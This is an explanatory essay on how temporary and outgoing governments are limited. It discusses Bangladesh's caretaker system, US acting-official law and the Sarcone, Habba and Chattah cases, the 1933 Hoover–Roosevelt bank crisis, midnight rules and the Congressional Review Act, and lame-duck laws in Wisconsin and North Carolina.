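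Bangladesh's formula did not depend on agreement, but a government could influence its result years in advance by changing when judges retired. The country must now decide whether to keep the formula. In July 2026 the law minister called holding the next election under a caretaker government "a political commitment" but left the form of that government open, according to Bonik Barta's *SC upholds ruling restoring caretaker govt provisions, referendums*. That month, The Daily Star's *The caretaker system can't be left vulnerable to majority control* (2026) argued that restoring the system was only a first step and that the selection process needed constitutional safeguards.

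A parliamentary committee chaired by the home minister, Salahuddin Ahmed, is considering several proposals. One would have the speaker of a new upper house lead the caretaker government, if both the ruling party and the opposition had consented to the speaker's election. Requiring consent would prevent a one-sided choice but could lead to deadlock, as it did in Pakistan in 2013. The parties might do better to agree on a list of acceptable people soon after an election, when neither side knows who will be in power at the next one, and to draw a name by lot when a caretaker is needed.

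The committee hopes to finish its report in December 2026, according to *Parliamentary committee targets December for recommendations on constitutional changes* (2026). None of its twelve members is from the opposition, which walked out when parliament set up the committee. The main opposition parties were also absent from the parliament that created the caretaker system in 1996, but they had demanded that system. This time the governing party is largely alone in designing the body that will oversee the next election.

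## United States: acting officials limited by who they are and how long they serve

An acting official in the United States can usually do anything the permanent holder of the post could do. The law mainly limits who may serve as an acting official and for how long.

*The Vacancies Act* (2026), a legal overview by the Congressional Research Service, quotes a 2019 appeals court ruling that an acting officer has "the same authority that could be exercised by the officer for whom he acts". An acting attorney general can therefore approve a prosecution or settle a lawsuit on the first day, without having to wait for or consult a successor. In New Zealand, by contrast, the acting ministers of December 2026 may not make significant decisions.

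In 2020 a federal court held that an acting secretary of homeland security could not use the secretary's statutory power to change who takes over if the post falls vacant. This is one of the few American limits that resemble a caretaker rule, because it stops a temporary official from choosing the next one.

Congress wrote the general limits on acting officials more to protect the Senate's role in appointments than to protect the successor. The Constitution requires the president to nominate senior officials and the Senate to confirm them. About 1,000 executive posts need Senate approval, according to the Second Circuit's *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2026), an appeals court ruling on a disputed acting prosecutor in New York. A president who could fill these posts with acting officials indefinitely would have little need to seek that approval.

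### Who may serve, and for how long

In 1792 Congress first let presidents fill some vacancies temporarily. A broader law of 1868 limited acting officials to ten days, and by 1988 Congress had raised the limit to 120. From the 1970s, however, the Justice Department maintained that the attorney general could ignore the limit by delegating a vacant post's duties to someone else. In the late 1990s the attorney general used such a delegation to put Bill Lann Lee in charge of the civil rights division, although the Senate had refused to confirm him. Congress responded with the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, usually called the Vacancies Act.

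Three classes of people may serve under the Act:

1. The first assistant to the vacant post, usually its deputy, who takes over automatically.
2. Someone the Senate has already confirmed for a different post, if the president chooses them.
3. A senior official of the same agency, if the president chooses them and they worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

An acting official may normally serve for 210 days from the date of the vacancy. The limit is longer at the start of a new presidency, because most of the previous president's appointees leave at once. If a post is vacant during the first 60 days after an inauguration, the 210 days begin 90 days after the inauguration or the vacancy, whichever is later. An acting official can therefore serve for 300 days in a post that falls vacant on inauguration day.

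An acting official may also serve past the limit while the Senate considers a first or second nomination, and for another 210 days each time the Senate rejects or returns the nomination or the president withdraws it. A president can therefore keep an acting official in place for well over a year by submitting successive nominations. The Act sets no time limit when the permanent official is only ill.

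### What the Act makes void

If nobody is lawfully acting, the post stays vacant and only the head of the agency may perform its exclusive duties, which are those that a statute or regulation requires that officer alone to perform. If anyone else performs one, the act has "no force or effect", and the agency may not ratify it later.

Suppose a statute requires a particular assistant secretary to approve certain land sales personally. The post falls vacant, the time limit passes with no nomination, and a deputy approves a sale the next day. The approval is void, and a new assistant secretary cannot approve the sale retroactively but would have to make a new decision. If the statute had let the assistant secretary delegate the approval, the deputy's decision could well be valid.

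The ban on ratification discourages agencies from relying on unlawful appointees. Without it, an agency could let such an appointee act freely and later have the decisions approved by officials under pressure to avoid disruption. Pakistan's Supreme Court let new ministers keep the caretaker appointments they wanted, which gave the successor government more choice but did less to deter the next caretaker from overstepping.

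The ban on ratification, however, applies only to exclusive duties, meaning those an officeholder cannot delegate. In 2018 Matthew Whitaker, then acting attorney general, signed a rule outlawing bump stocks, devices that help a rifle fire rapidly. A challenger argued that Whitaker had no right to the post. The next attorney general, William Barr, ratified the rule, and in 2022 an appeals court allowed this because the attorney general could delegate the power to make such rules.

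Nobody in government routinely checks that an acting official is within these limits before the official makes a decision. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reports violations, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the limits are enforced mainly through lawsuits by people harmed by a decision. An unlawful decision that harms nobody in particular may therefore never reach a judge.

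### Eaton and SW General

The Supreme Court's leading case on temporary service is *United States v. Eaton* (1898), a dispute over pay. Lewis Eaton, a missionary, ran the consulate in Siam, now Thailand, after the consul general fell ill and left. The court held that Eaton could exercise the consul general's powers without Senate confirmation because he had them only for a "limited time, and under special and temporary conditions".

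This makes practical sense, because a distant consulate could not close for months while the Senate considered a replacement. But the court did not define "temporary" or decide how long someone may run a major department without confirmation.

*NLRB v. SW General* (2017) was about an acting official who served for more than three years. In 2010 President Barack Obama chose Lafe Solomon as acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers. Obama nominated him for the permanent job the following January, but the Senate never confirmed him. An ambulance company facing a complaint from Solomon's office argued that he could not continue as acting general counsel once he was nominated.

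The court agreed by six votes to two. Under the Act, a person nominated for a vacant post generally may not also fill it temporarily, unless they were its first assistant for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy. The government had argued that this restriction applied only to first assistants. The ruling prevents a president from giving a nominee the job while the Senate is still deciding. Oddly, it also means that the person a president thinks best suited to the job often cannot do it temporarily, while someone the president never intends to nominate can.

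Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result, but he thought the Constitution probably barred the president from giving Solomon such an important post without the Senate's consent, even if a statute allowed it. He also thought three years was too long to count as temporary under *Eaton*. Other courts have not settled the constitutional question.

### The Sarcone subpoenas

The disputes of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district. A separate statute lets the attorney general appoint an interim US attorney for up to 120 days. After that, the district's judges may appoint someone until the Senate confirms a permanent choice. In northern New York, the Justice Department used the interim statute first and then turned to the Vacancies Act to keep the same man, John Sarcone, in charge:

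- **17 February 2025:** The Senate-confirmed US attorney, Carla Freedman, left. Her first assistant, Daniel Hanlon, automatically became acting US attorney.
- **17 March 2025:** Sarcone replaced Hanlon on a 120-day interim appointment.
- **14 July 2025:** Sarcone's term ran out, and the district's judges declined to appoint anyone. The department moved Hanlon to another job and made Sarcone first assistant. It also named him a "special attorney" with all the powers of a US attorney, for an indefinite period.
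- **5 August 2025:** The office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, received two grand jury subpoenas that Sarcone had obtained. They demanded documents about its lawsuits against the National Rifle Association and Donald Trump.
- **8 January 2026:** A federal judge quashed the subpoenas, which cancelled them, and barred Sarcone from the investigations.
- **21 August 2026:** The Second Circuit upheld both orders. Two judges agreed on the appointment, and Judge Park dissented.

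The department's purpose is fairly clear from the form appointing Sarcone as first assistant, which gave the reason as serving as acting US attorney for 210 days. Yet Sarcone told the district's chief judge that he was now serving in that role "indefinitely".

Everyone agreed that the time limit had not run out when Sarcone obtained the subpoenas. The 210 days from Freedman's departure would have ended in mid-September 2025, but the extension for a new presidency moved the deadline to December. The case therefore depended on whether he belonged to one of the eligible classes, or could use a US attorney's powers without belonging to one.

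### Whether a new first assistant can take over

The government argued that the Act makes "the first assistant" the acting official, and that Sarcone had become the first assistant. The Second Circuit held that only the person who is first assistant when the vacancy arises takes over automatically. Judge Guido Calabresi, writing for the majority, compared this to the death of a president, when the vice president at that moment takes over and someone who becomes vice president a month later has no claim.

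Calabresi's best argument draws on the Act as a whole. Congress required the president's other choices to have Senate confirmation or experience in the agency. If the attorney general could make anyone first assistant after a vacancy, a government could easily avoid those requirements and install an unqualified loyalist, because a first assistant needs neither.

Park relied mainly on the wording of the 1998 Act, which refers to the first assistant "to the office", whereas the previous law referred to a departing officer's "first assistant". In Park's view, this means the job matters, not who held it on a particular day. One of the Act's sponsors had said the change was meant to "depersonalize" the first assistant. The rule for senior agency staff also expressly requires service before the vacancy, so Congress knew how to write such a condition when it wanted one.

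He also found a weakness in the majority's logic. If the automatic rule operated only at the moment Freedman left, Hanlon could not have taken over again when Sarcone's interim term ended five months later, in July, even if he had still been first assistant. Yet the lawyers for James's office conceded that, in that case, he could have.

Both sides claimed support from the Act's history. Senator Joseph Lieberman had objected that an early draft seemed to cover only existing first assistants. Congress then changed the wording to first assistant "to the office" and added the class of senior agency staff. Calabresi pointed out that Lieberman praised the added class and did not mention a change to the rule for first assistants. Park replied that Lieberman had not credited the added class alone.

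In 1999 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the first assistant had to be in place when the vacancy occurred. It reversed this advice in 2001, and the GAO agreed with the new view that year. Park noted 31 later examples from the Justice Department alone, under presidents of both parties.

Park's reading of the phrase itself is better, but the executive's appeals to its own past practice are weak because Congress passed the Act to stop the executive from bypassing the Senate. The majority's reading also gives the qualification rules more effect. Park showed that those rules would still matter for many cabinet posts, whose deputies themselves need Senate confirmation, but this argument is much weaker for posts such as US attorney, where the attorney general can choose the deputy freely.

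The majority's rule creates a problem when a new president arrives. US attorneys and other senior officials often resign together with their deputies, which leaves nobody to take over automatically. The president would then have to choose a confirmed official from elsewhere or an experienced member of the agency's staff. Park thought this could force a new president to rely on the previous one's appointees or on career officials. That reliance seems tolerable for a few months.

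### Giving someone the duties without the title

The government's second argument was that Sarcone did not need to be acting US attorney, because the attorney general may delegate almost any function to others in the department and had given him all the powers of a US attorney.

The Act makes its own rules the "exclusive means" of authorising an acting official, and a general power to delegate does not count as an exception. But some courts have held that this restriction covers only exclusive duties, meaning those that only the officeholder may perform. In 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, used this reasoning in *Arthrex* to allow the commissioner for patents to perform all the patent office director's non-exclusive duties while the director's post was vacant.

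On that reading the Act restricts very little, because few duties are exclusive. In Sarcone's case the government identified no exclusive duties for US attorneys. (A judge in the same district did find that the department could not delegate one power to Sarcone, that of authorising requests for certain tax records.) The attorney general could therefore put any lawyer in charge of a district for a whole presidential term, without meeting the Act's requirements on qualifications or length of service.

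The Second Circuit rejected the *Arthrex* reading because Congress wrote that the narrow definition of a duty applies "in this section", meaning the section on void acts. For the rule on exclusive means, the majority looked at what a person does rather than their title, and reasoned that someone who receives all the duties of a vacant post is in substance an acting official. Agencies may still delegate particular duties, and the court declined to say how many would be too many.

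Park objected that this line is hard to find, asking whether the delegation would be lawful if the attorney general held back a handful of cases. He also argued that a delegate has less power than an acting official, because a delegate cannot perform exclusive duties and people can challenge the scope of the delegation. The vagueness is a problem for officials who want to know whether their decisions will stand. But a complete delegation was an easy case, and Park's alternative would let the department repeat almost exactly what it did with Bill Lann Lee, as long as it avoided the word "acting".

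In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the government's request for Supreme Court review of a similar case from Nevada, Sauer, Duva and colleagues defend delegation as long-standing practice. They note that Brian Boynton led the Justice Department's civil division for all of Joe Biden's presidency, much of it as principal deputy. His example shows that both parties have used delegation and that it can make a temporary arrangement last for much of a presidential term.

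Congress could make the line clearer by making more duties exclusive. For each senior post, it could list a few important decisions that nobody may delegate, such as approving charges against an elected official. Deputies could then keep the office running for as long as necessary, while the listed decisions waited for a lawful acting official or went to the head of the agency. The list would have to be short to avoid overloading agency heads.

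Presidents have also claimed an inherent constitutional power to appoint acting officials outside the Act. The Justice Department made this argument in March 2025 for the boards of two small foreign aid agencies. By April 2026, every court that had ruled on the claim had rejected it, according to the Congressional Research Service, although appeals continued.

### New Jersey, Nevada and the Supreme Court

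Two other appeals courts have reached the same conclusions. In December 2025 the Third Circuit ruled against Alina Habba, a former personal lawyer to Trump who was running the US attorney's office in New Jersey. The unanimous ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on these appointments, according to SCOTUSblog. Executive Functions, a legal newsletter, reports that the court also held that delegating all of a US attorney's powers to her was unlawful.

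The Ninth Circuit followed on 17 August 2026 in Sigal Chattah's case in Nevada. Chattah had resigned just before her 120 days ran out and become first assistant (Sheehan 2026, *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors*). Both of Nevada's senators opposed her, which made confirmation very unlikely. The president has since nominated someone else for the permanent post, but Chattah was still in the office in November.

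On 8 September, the government asked the Supreme Court to review the Nevada ruling, warning of "chaos at the next presidential transition" and of confusion in five western offices that together handle more than 8,000 cases a year. It then filed a second petition, in Sarcone's case, raising the same two questions. The Second Circuit had put its ruling in that case on hold but refused to let Sarcone rejoin the investigations.

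The Supreme Court's docket for the Nevada case, *United States v. Devonte Devon Jackson, et al* (2026), shows that the justices were due to consider it at their private conference on 4 December 2026. Sheehan reports that the New York case was on the same list. Review is more likely because the appeals courts disagree about delegation, but four of the nine justices must vote to grant it. All three courts that have ruled on new first assistants ruled against the government.

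### Undoing what an unlawful official did

Judges have chosen different remedies for similar appointments. In Nevada, the trial judge barred Chattah from supervising the criminal cases but let the indictments stand. The New York judge removed Sarcone from the investigations and also cancelled his subpoenas. The case summary *In Re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (Abufarha, 2026) cites rulings from New Jersey, Nevada and California as precedents for that removal.

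Sarcone had requested the subpoenas himself, and no other prosecutor's name appeared on them. The Second Circuit held that a court should normally invalidate an act by an official who had no power to perform it. It accepted that the attorney general might lawfully have given Sarcone narrower authority to run these particular investigations, and might still do so. But it would not uphold the subpoenas merely because someone could have obtained them properly.

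Neither the majority nor the dissent considered whether a temporary prosecutor should be investigating a state official who had sued the president. James's office had argued that the subpoenas were retaliation, but the courts decided the case without ruling on that claim. If Hanlon had requested the same subpoenas during his month as acting US attorney, the objection to Sarcone's appointment would not have applied to him. Under Australia's caretaker guidance, by contrast, the political dispute would be one of the first things for an official to consider.

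Cancelling two subpoenas was simple because James's office had not yet handed over the documents, but voiding months of decisions is much harder. In March 2026 a federal judge held that Kari Lake had unlawfully served as acting head of the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees the broadcaster Voice of America. The judge voided the actions she took in that role over several months of 2025, including mass layoffs.

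A ruling like this can formally restore people's jobs, and perhaps their lost pay, but it cannot bring back staff who have moved abroad or found other work, or the broadcasts that listeners missed. It may also hurt people who relied on the decisions in good faith, such as a contractor who took on work because the agency had cut its own staff. Voiding is therefore a strong sanction when a decision exists mainly on paper, but a weaker one once it has changed an organisation.

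Courts could reduce this harm by ruling earlier. An unlawful appointment can usually be identified on the first day, because the dates and job titles are on record. Deciding whether a policy was too large for a caretaker may take a judge months of evidence. Congress could let people challenge an acting official's eligibility as soon as the official takes over, without waiting for a harmful decision. This would bring some weak lawsuits, but the question is narrow enough for a court to answer quickly.

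### The case for acting officials

The law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell argued in *Actings* (*Columbia Law Review*, 2020) that temporary leaders are a normal and often necessary part of government, and that many bring experience and stability to an agency. A career official who has spent years in a department may run it better than a nominee from outside.

Delays in the Senate strengthen this argument. Park points out that the Senate confirmed none of Trump's nominees for US attorney in the first nine months of the second term, partly because the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had put a hold on Justice Department nominees in protest. The Senate had confirmed 31 by the end of 2025. Someone has to supervise prosecutions while nominees wait, and a vacancy helps neither defendants nor victims.

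Critics reply that presidents also use acting officials to avoid the Senate when it is able to act. Lieberman complained in 1998 that administrations of both parties had left temporary officials in senior posts for long periods. Trump said in 2019 that he liked acting officials because they gave him "more flexibility". A president may even be able to dismiss a confirmed official and choose an acting replacement from the eligible classes the same day. Some lawyers doubt that the Vacancies Act applies when a president fires an official, but O'Connell found that the text, history and policy arguments favour applying it.

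Both arguments have merit because they concern different kinds of officials. O'Connell's is strongest for a deputy who was already in the agency and steps up for a few months. It is much weaker for an outsider whom the president installs after the vacancy and the Senate would probably reject. The Second Circuit's rule separates the two fairly well, since the existing deputy takes over automatically and the president's other choices must meet a test of experience or confirmation.

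### Why acting heads may hold back anyway

Acting officials have full powers, but many use them cautiously. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan group that works to improve the federal government, compares them to substitute teachers. A substitute may be an excellent teacher, but the class knows that someone else will soon be in charge, and the substitute has little reason to take on problems that need years of work.

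Acting officials have several practical reasons for this caution. Staff who dislike a new policy can delay it until the acting head leaves. Members of Congress may prefer to negotiate with someone who will still be there next year. A career official who fills in for six months will often return to a lower post under the successor, and so has good reason not to surprise that person. Any major decision also risks a lawsuit over whether the official had the authority to make it.

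These pressures can produce something close to caretaker restraint without a rule, but they are poorly targeted, and an acting head may postpone a necessary reorganisation as readily as a doubtful one. They also work only on people who expect to leave. An official who hopes for the permanent job, or for another favour from the president, may want to achieve something dramatic quickly. Lake's layoffs and Sarcone's subpoenas were not cautious actions.

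The rule in *SW General* partly addresses this, because it bars most nominees from temporarily filling the post they are nominated for. But a president can avoid the rule by not nominating anyone. When the Second Circuit ruled in August 2026, eighteen months after Freedman left, the president had still not sent the Senate a nominee for northern New York. Sarcone was still running the office, although the government conceded that his time as acting US attorney had expired.

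## Outgoing presidents and legislatures that keep full power

An American president who loses an election keeps every power of the office until noon on inauguration day. No caretaker convention applies. The president may still issue regulations, pardon criminals and order military strikes, and the outgoing Congress may still pass laws. The fairly short wait protects the successor, as does the power of a new president and Congress to undo much of what the old ones did.

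The wait between a US presidential election and the inauguration used to be longer. Franklin Roosevelt beat President Herbert Hoover on 8 November 1932 but could not take office until 4 March 1933, 116 days later. By then most of the country's banks had closed or were limiting withdrawals.

### Hoover, Roosevelt and the banks

Hoover and Roosevelt first disagreed about debts that European governments owed the United States. Hoover wanted talks to begin at once and asked Roosevelt to help choose the American delegates, according to Hoover and Roosevelt's *Exchange of Letters between President Hoover and President-Elect Roosevelt* (1932). Roosevelt declined to share responsibility for the talks while "wholly lacking in any attendant authority". Hoover replied that he only wanted the preparatory work done by people Roosevelt trusted. Roosevelt still refused, because foreign governments might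 treat his representatives' presence as a moral commitment. He suggested that Hoover appoint his own people, make clear that they could not bind the country, and keep Roosevelt informed.

Roosevelt was proposing roughly the limits that Australia's guidance now sets for negotiations during a caretaker period. But his refusal shows a weakness in New Zealand's rule that an outgoing government must follow its successor's advice on urgent matters. David Lange was eager to give advice in 1984, but a successor who expects to benefit from a clean break or wants to avoid blame for a crisis may prefer not to.

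As the banking crisis worsened in February, Hoover wrote Roosevelt a confidential letter on the 18th asking for a public promise that the new government would not inflate the currency and would balance the budget, with new taxes if necessary (Hoover, 1933, *Letter from Herbert Hoover to Franklin D. Roosevelt*). This went well beyond consultation, and Hoover admitted to a Republican senator two days later that such a promise would mean abandoning most of Roosevelt's programme. On 28 February he repeated the request and urged Roosevelt to call the new Congress into session soon after the inauguration (Hoover, *Hoover–Roosevelt Exchanges*).

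Roosevelt had written an answer to the first letter on 20 February, but his secretary took it for a rough draft and did not send it. The answer reached Hoover on 1 March with a covering note. Roosevelt (1933, in *Hoover–Roosevelt Exchanges*) argued in the answer that "mere statements" would not help, because few banks could repay all their depositors. In the covering note, he was inclined to agree with Hoover about an early session of Congress.

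By the next night officials wanted Hoover to declare a national bank holiday, closing every bank for a few days to stop people withdrawing cash and gold. Francis Awalt, the acting head of the office that supervised national banks, was in the room and recounts the negotiation in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (Awalt, 1969). Hoover would close the banks for three days if Roosevelt promised to call Congress to pass emergency legislation. Hoover's attorney general had warned him that his legal authority, a 1917 law on trading with the enemy, was a "mere shoe string". Roosevelt would promise nothing, but he suggested that Hoover close the banks until noon on Saturday 4 March, when Roosevelt would take over responsibility.

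They made no progress the next day, when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost more than $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency. Officials spent the night persuading state governors to close the banks instead. By the morning of the inauguration, banks in 37 states had closed or were restricting withdrawals, according to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*. Roosevelt declared the national holiday at 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March, using drafts that officials had prepared for Hoover.

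Roosevelt could have been more helpful, since he already expected to call Congress early. But only Hoover could sign the order closing the banks, and Roosevelt's suggestion was a good temporary measure. It would have lasted less than two days, and Roosevelt could have reopened the banks once he was president. Hoover's legal doubts were serious, though Congress could have approved the order afterwards, as it did for Roosevelt on 9 March.

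Their officials cooperated much better. On the day he left office, Ogden Mills, Hoover's treasury secretary, sent his successor an outline for reopening the banks, and it became the basis of the new government's plan. Awalt supplied a draft law on reorganising failed banks that he had kept locked away. Banks holding 90% of the country's banking resources were open again by 15 March, although about 4,000 others never reopened.

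### A shorter wait

Congress had proposed a remedy, the Twentieth Amendment, in March 1932, and the states completed ratification on 23 January 1933, according to the Reagan Library. The amendment moved the start of a president's term from 4 March to 20 January and that of a new Congress to 3 January, but it took effect too late to help Roosevelt. Before the amendment, a new Congress often did not meet until more than a year after its election.

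The Constitutional Accountability Center's *This Day in Constitutional History* quotes the legal scholar Akhil Amar, who describes the purpose of the Twentieth Amendment as "clipping the wings of electoral lame ducks". The amendment shortened their time in office after an election but did not reduce their powers. After the election of November 2024, Joe Biden remained president with full powers for 76 days, and the old Congress could sit for most of that period. A new president needs some of this time to choose staff and prepare, but an outgoing one can use it to finish a good deal of business.

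### Midnight rules

Much of that business consists of regulations. Congress often passes laws in general terms and leaves federal agencies to write binding rules on the details. An agency normally publishes a proposal, considers public comments and then issues a final rule. Repealing the rule usually requires the same steps, which can take a year or more. Rules that agencies issue in a president's last months are called "midnight" rules.

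Agencies do issue more rules at the end of a presidency, but the size of the increase depends on what is counted. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies government procedure, cites a finding that the official journal of regulations grew by an average of 17% in the three months after a presidential election. That figure is based on page counts, which include a lot of minor business. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2023) counted only rules with large economic effects, generally at least $100 million a year. At the end of the Clinton, Bush and Obama presidencies, agencies issued about 2.5 times as many of these rules between 23 September and 20 January as in the same weeks of other years. At the end of Donald Trump's first term, they issued about 3 times as many, or 2.6 times as many without rules on Covid-19.

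There is less evidence that late rules are worse. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, found in *Shining a Light on the "Midnight Rule" Boogeyman* (2016) that the White House spent an average of 47 days on its final review of major rules in the transitions of 2000 and 2008, compared with 48 at other times. Reviews took longer than usual in the 2000 transition, but in the 2008 transition they were 12 days shorter than earlier that year. Ellig and McLaughlin found in *Regulating at Midnight* that agencies did poorer economic analysis for rules they proposed after 1 June 2008, and made less use of it. They could not tell whether officials were rushing or expected the next government to make the final decision.

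Evidence on public participation is also mixed. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2018) found that agencies under Clinton, Bush and Obama were more likely to seek public comment on late rules than on others, which suggests that many of the late rules had long been in preparation. Under Trump, the public had less opportunity to comment on late rules than on others. Agencies also frequently ignored the waiting periods that let Congress review a rule, though they did so in ordinary years too. Obama's agencies broke these requirements for 36% of late major rules and 27% of other major rules, while the figures under Trump were 21% and 36%.

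ACUS's *Midnight Rules* (2012) concluded that most late rules were routine or had begun well before the election. It attributed the increase mainly to outside delays, people working to deadlines, and a natural wish to finish before leaving. ACUS opposed a general halt to late rulemaking because many programmes need regular rules and some have legal deadlines. It recommended that agencies finish significant rules before the election where possible and explain the timing of any they issue afterwards. It also recommended that they consider having a late rule take effect at least 90 days into the new presidency, so that the new government could review it and withdraw it before then.

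The 90-day suggestion is the best of these. It would let an outgoing government finish its work and leave the successor a real choice, although the successor would still have to take public comment before withdrawing the rule. ACUS also advised against late rules on how the government itself works, such as requirements for agencies to consult one another, unless there was a pressing need. A new government has to operate under such rules, and delaying them is unlikely to do much harm to anyone outside it. But an outgoing president who wants to bind a successor can ignore all this advice.

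### Undoing a late rule

New presidents have routinely ordered a freeze on their first day. What a freeze can do depends on how far the rule has got:

1. If the agency has not sent the rule for publication, the new government can simply hold it back.
2. If the agency has sent the rule but the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes rules, has not yet put it on public display, the agency can usually withdraw it.
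3. If the rule has appeared but has not taken effect, the agency may try to postpone its starting date, typically by 60 days.
4. If the rule is in effect, the agency generally has to propose a repeal and take comments.

The third step is legally uncertain. In 2001 George W. Bush's government postponed a Clinton rule on air-conditioner efficiency and then replaced it with a weaker one. The Second Circuit ruled in 2004 that the government had acted unlawfully, partly because it had delayed the rule without asking for public comment. ACUS took no position on whether such delays were legal and suggested that Congress expressly authorise them for up to 60 days.

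The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to undo finished rules. Agencies must submit each new rule to Congress, which can cancel it by passing a resolution that the president signs. The resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where a minority can normally block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed. Congress has a limited period to act, based on 60 days of sittings. Under the look-back provision, if Congress adjourns before that period ends, the new Congress gets a fresh one and can cancel rules from roughly the last five months of a presidency.

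Suppose an agency issued a rule in October 2024. The president then in office would veto a resolution cancelling it, but in February 2025 a new Congress could pass the same resolution and a new president could sign it. The Congressional Review Act therefore works mainly when one party wins the presidency and both houses. A president who faces a hostile Senate inherits the midnight rules without this quick way to cancel them.

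Congress overturned one rule this way in 2001, 16 during Trump's first term, and three in 2021. In 2025 it overturned 22, more than in all previous years combined. Trump has signed 38 of the 42 resolutions that have become law, according to Ballotpedia (2025).

### How agencies and Congress adapted

The Biden administration knew about the look-back period and tried to finish its most important rules before it began. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center reports in *2024 Regulatory Year in Review* (2025) that agencies published 66 significant rules in April 2024, more than in any other month in its data, which begin under Ronald Reagan. An early estimate had put the start of the look-back period at 22 May, but it turned out to be 16 August.

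Victoria's ministers signed the East West Link contract before their restricted period began, and Biden's agencies similarly finished rules before a cutoff date they could only estimate. The consequences were milder in Biden's case, because rules finished in April faced months of public debate before the election and a later government could still repeal them by the ordinary procedure. There was still a midnight rush. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Biden's Midnight Unified Agenda* notes that agencies planned 35 of their most significant final rules for December and January, although a typical month has fewer than five actions that significant, including those that are not final rules.

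Congress overturned few of the large late rules. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) counts more than 100 major rules from the look-back period that agencies had not issued under court-approved deadlines. Congress cancelled two of them. Richard Revesz, who signed the analysis, ran the White House office that managed the timing of Biden's rules, so he has a reason to present the low number as that office's success. The number may also be low because the new majority found most of the rules acceptable or lacked the time to overturn more.

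Some of the rules that Congress cancelled were not last-minute manoeuvres. Campaign groups had successfully sued to make agencies issue five of them, and courts had set deadlines that fell in the look-back period. Cancellation also bars the agency from ever issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it. Courts have not settled how similar a rule must be to fall under this ban, though one appeals court has read it narrowly.

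Nine of the 22 resolutions cancelled something other than late rules submitted in the usual way. Three cancelled permissions for California to set stricter vehicle standards, one of them from 2023, although the GAO and the Senate's adviser on procedure had both concluded that these were not rules under the Act. The other six cancelled plans for managing federal land, the oldest from 2022. The agency had never submitted these plans to Congress because it did not regard them as rules, so the period for challenging them did not start until the GAO decided in 2025 that they were. In April 2026 both houses used the same method against a ban, more than three years old, on mining in part of a Minnesota forest, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

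A law that mainly let a new majority review its predecessor's last months now reaches unsubmitted land plans from as far back as 1996, and businesses hold oil and gas leases that depend on those plans. Reversal was supposed to protect the successor's freedom to act, but a cancellation that permanently bars similar rules also restricts the successor after that, who may have won an election by promising to bring the rule back. Congress could fix this by letting the ban expire at the next presidential inauguration.

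Cancelling a rule after it takes effect can also be too late for people who have already paid to comply. Major rules must therefore normally wait 60 days before taking effect, but GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that agencies allowed less time for 119 of the 462 major rules of Biden's term without claiming an exception. Congress received some of these rules after their effective dates.

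### What a successor cannot take back

A pardon takes effect at once, and no later president can withdraw it. On his last morning in office in January 2001, Bill Clinton pardoned Marc Rich, a financier who had fled the country to avoid tax charges and whose former wife had given money to Clinton's party. Prosecutors and congressional committees investigated, but the pardon stood. In December 2024 Biden commuted the sentences of 37 of the 40 prisoners on federal death row to life imprisonment. Trump opposed the commutations but could not reverse them.

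Pardons are meant to be irreversible, since a pardon that the next president could cancel would be worth little to the person who received it. Their timing is harder to defend, because a president who waits until after the election shields both the president and the party from the voters' judgement on the pardon. A constitutional amendment could bar pardons between the election and the inauguration, with an exception for prisoners facing execution. Presidents would then grant controversial pardons earlier, which would be an improvement because voters could respond.

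An outgoing president's judicial appointments are hard to reverse, because federal judges serve for life and a new president cannot dismiss them. After John Adams lost the election of 1800, his party created 16 new judgeships, and he filled them in his last weeks. The next Congress removed these "midnight judges" by abolishing their courts. That remedy worked once, but it did considerable damage to the idea that judges are independent.

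### Wisconsin and North Carolina

Outgoing legislatures can go further than presidents because they can change what the next officeholders are allowed to do. In November 2018, Wisconsin elected two Democrats, Tony Evers as governor and Josh Kaul as attorney general. Both had promised to withdraw the state from a lawsuit against the Affordable Care Act. Republicans held both houses and, until January, the governor's office. They called an extraordinary session in December and passed a set of bills overnight. The defeated governor, Scott Walker, signed them on 14 December, about three weeks before he left office.

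Under the new laws, Kaul needed a legislative committee's approval to settle or drop many lawsuits. Other provisions limited the governor's control over benefit programmes and the state's economic development agency, and restricted how agencies could publish guidance. Scott Fitzgerald, who led the Republicans in the state senate, said they had trusted Walker with such matters but did not trust Evers.

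The court cases took more than six years. In March 2019 a judge blocked the laws, ruling that the session itself was unlawful, and Evers and Kaul withdrew from the health insurance case while the laws were blocked. The state's Supreme Court ruled the session lawful that June by four votes to three. In July 2020 it upheld most of the restrictions, at least in general, but struck down those on guidance. It was not until June 2025 that the court held, unanimously, that the legislature could not require its approval for settlements in two important classes of case. By then Kaul had served a full term and more than half of a second one under the restriction.

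North Carolina's legislature did something similar in 2024. Voters had elected a Democratic governor, Josh Stein, and ended the three-fifths majority in the state house that Republicans needed to override a governor's veto. Before the new members took their seats, Republicans passed a bill titled as hurricane relief. It moved the power to appoint the state elections board from the governor to the state auditor, an office a Republican had just won. It also barred the new attorney general, another Democrat, from opposing the legislature's positions in court. The outgoing governor vetoed the bill, and the house completed the override on 11 December.

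A three-judge panel ruled in April 2025 that the transfer of the elections board was unconstitutional. A week later the state's Court of Appeals suspended that ruling, and in May the state Supreme Court declined to intervene while the appeal continued. The auditor appointed a board with a Republican majority, which promptly replaced its director. A court could later return the power to the governor but could not rerun any elections the new board had supervised in the meantime.

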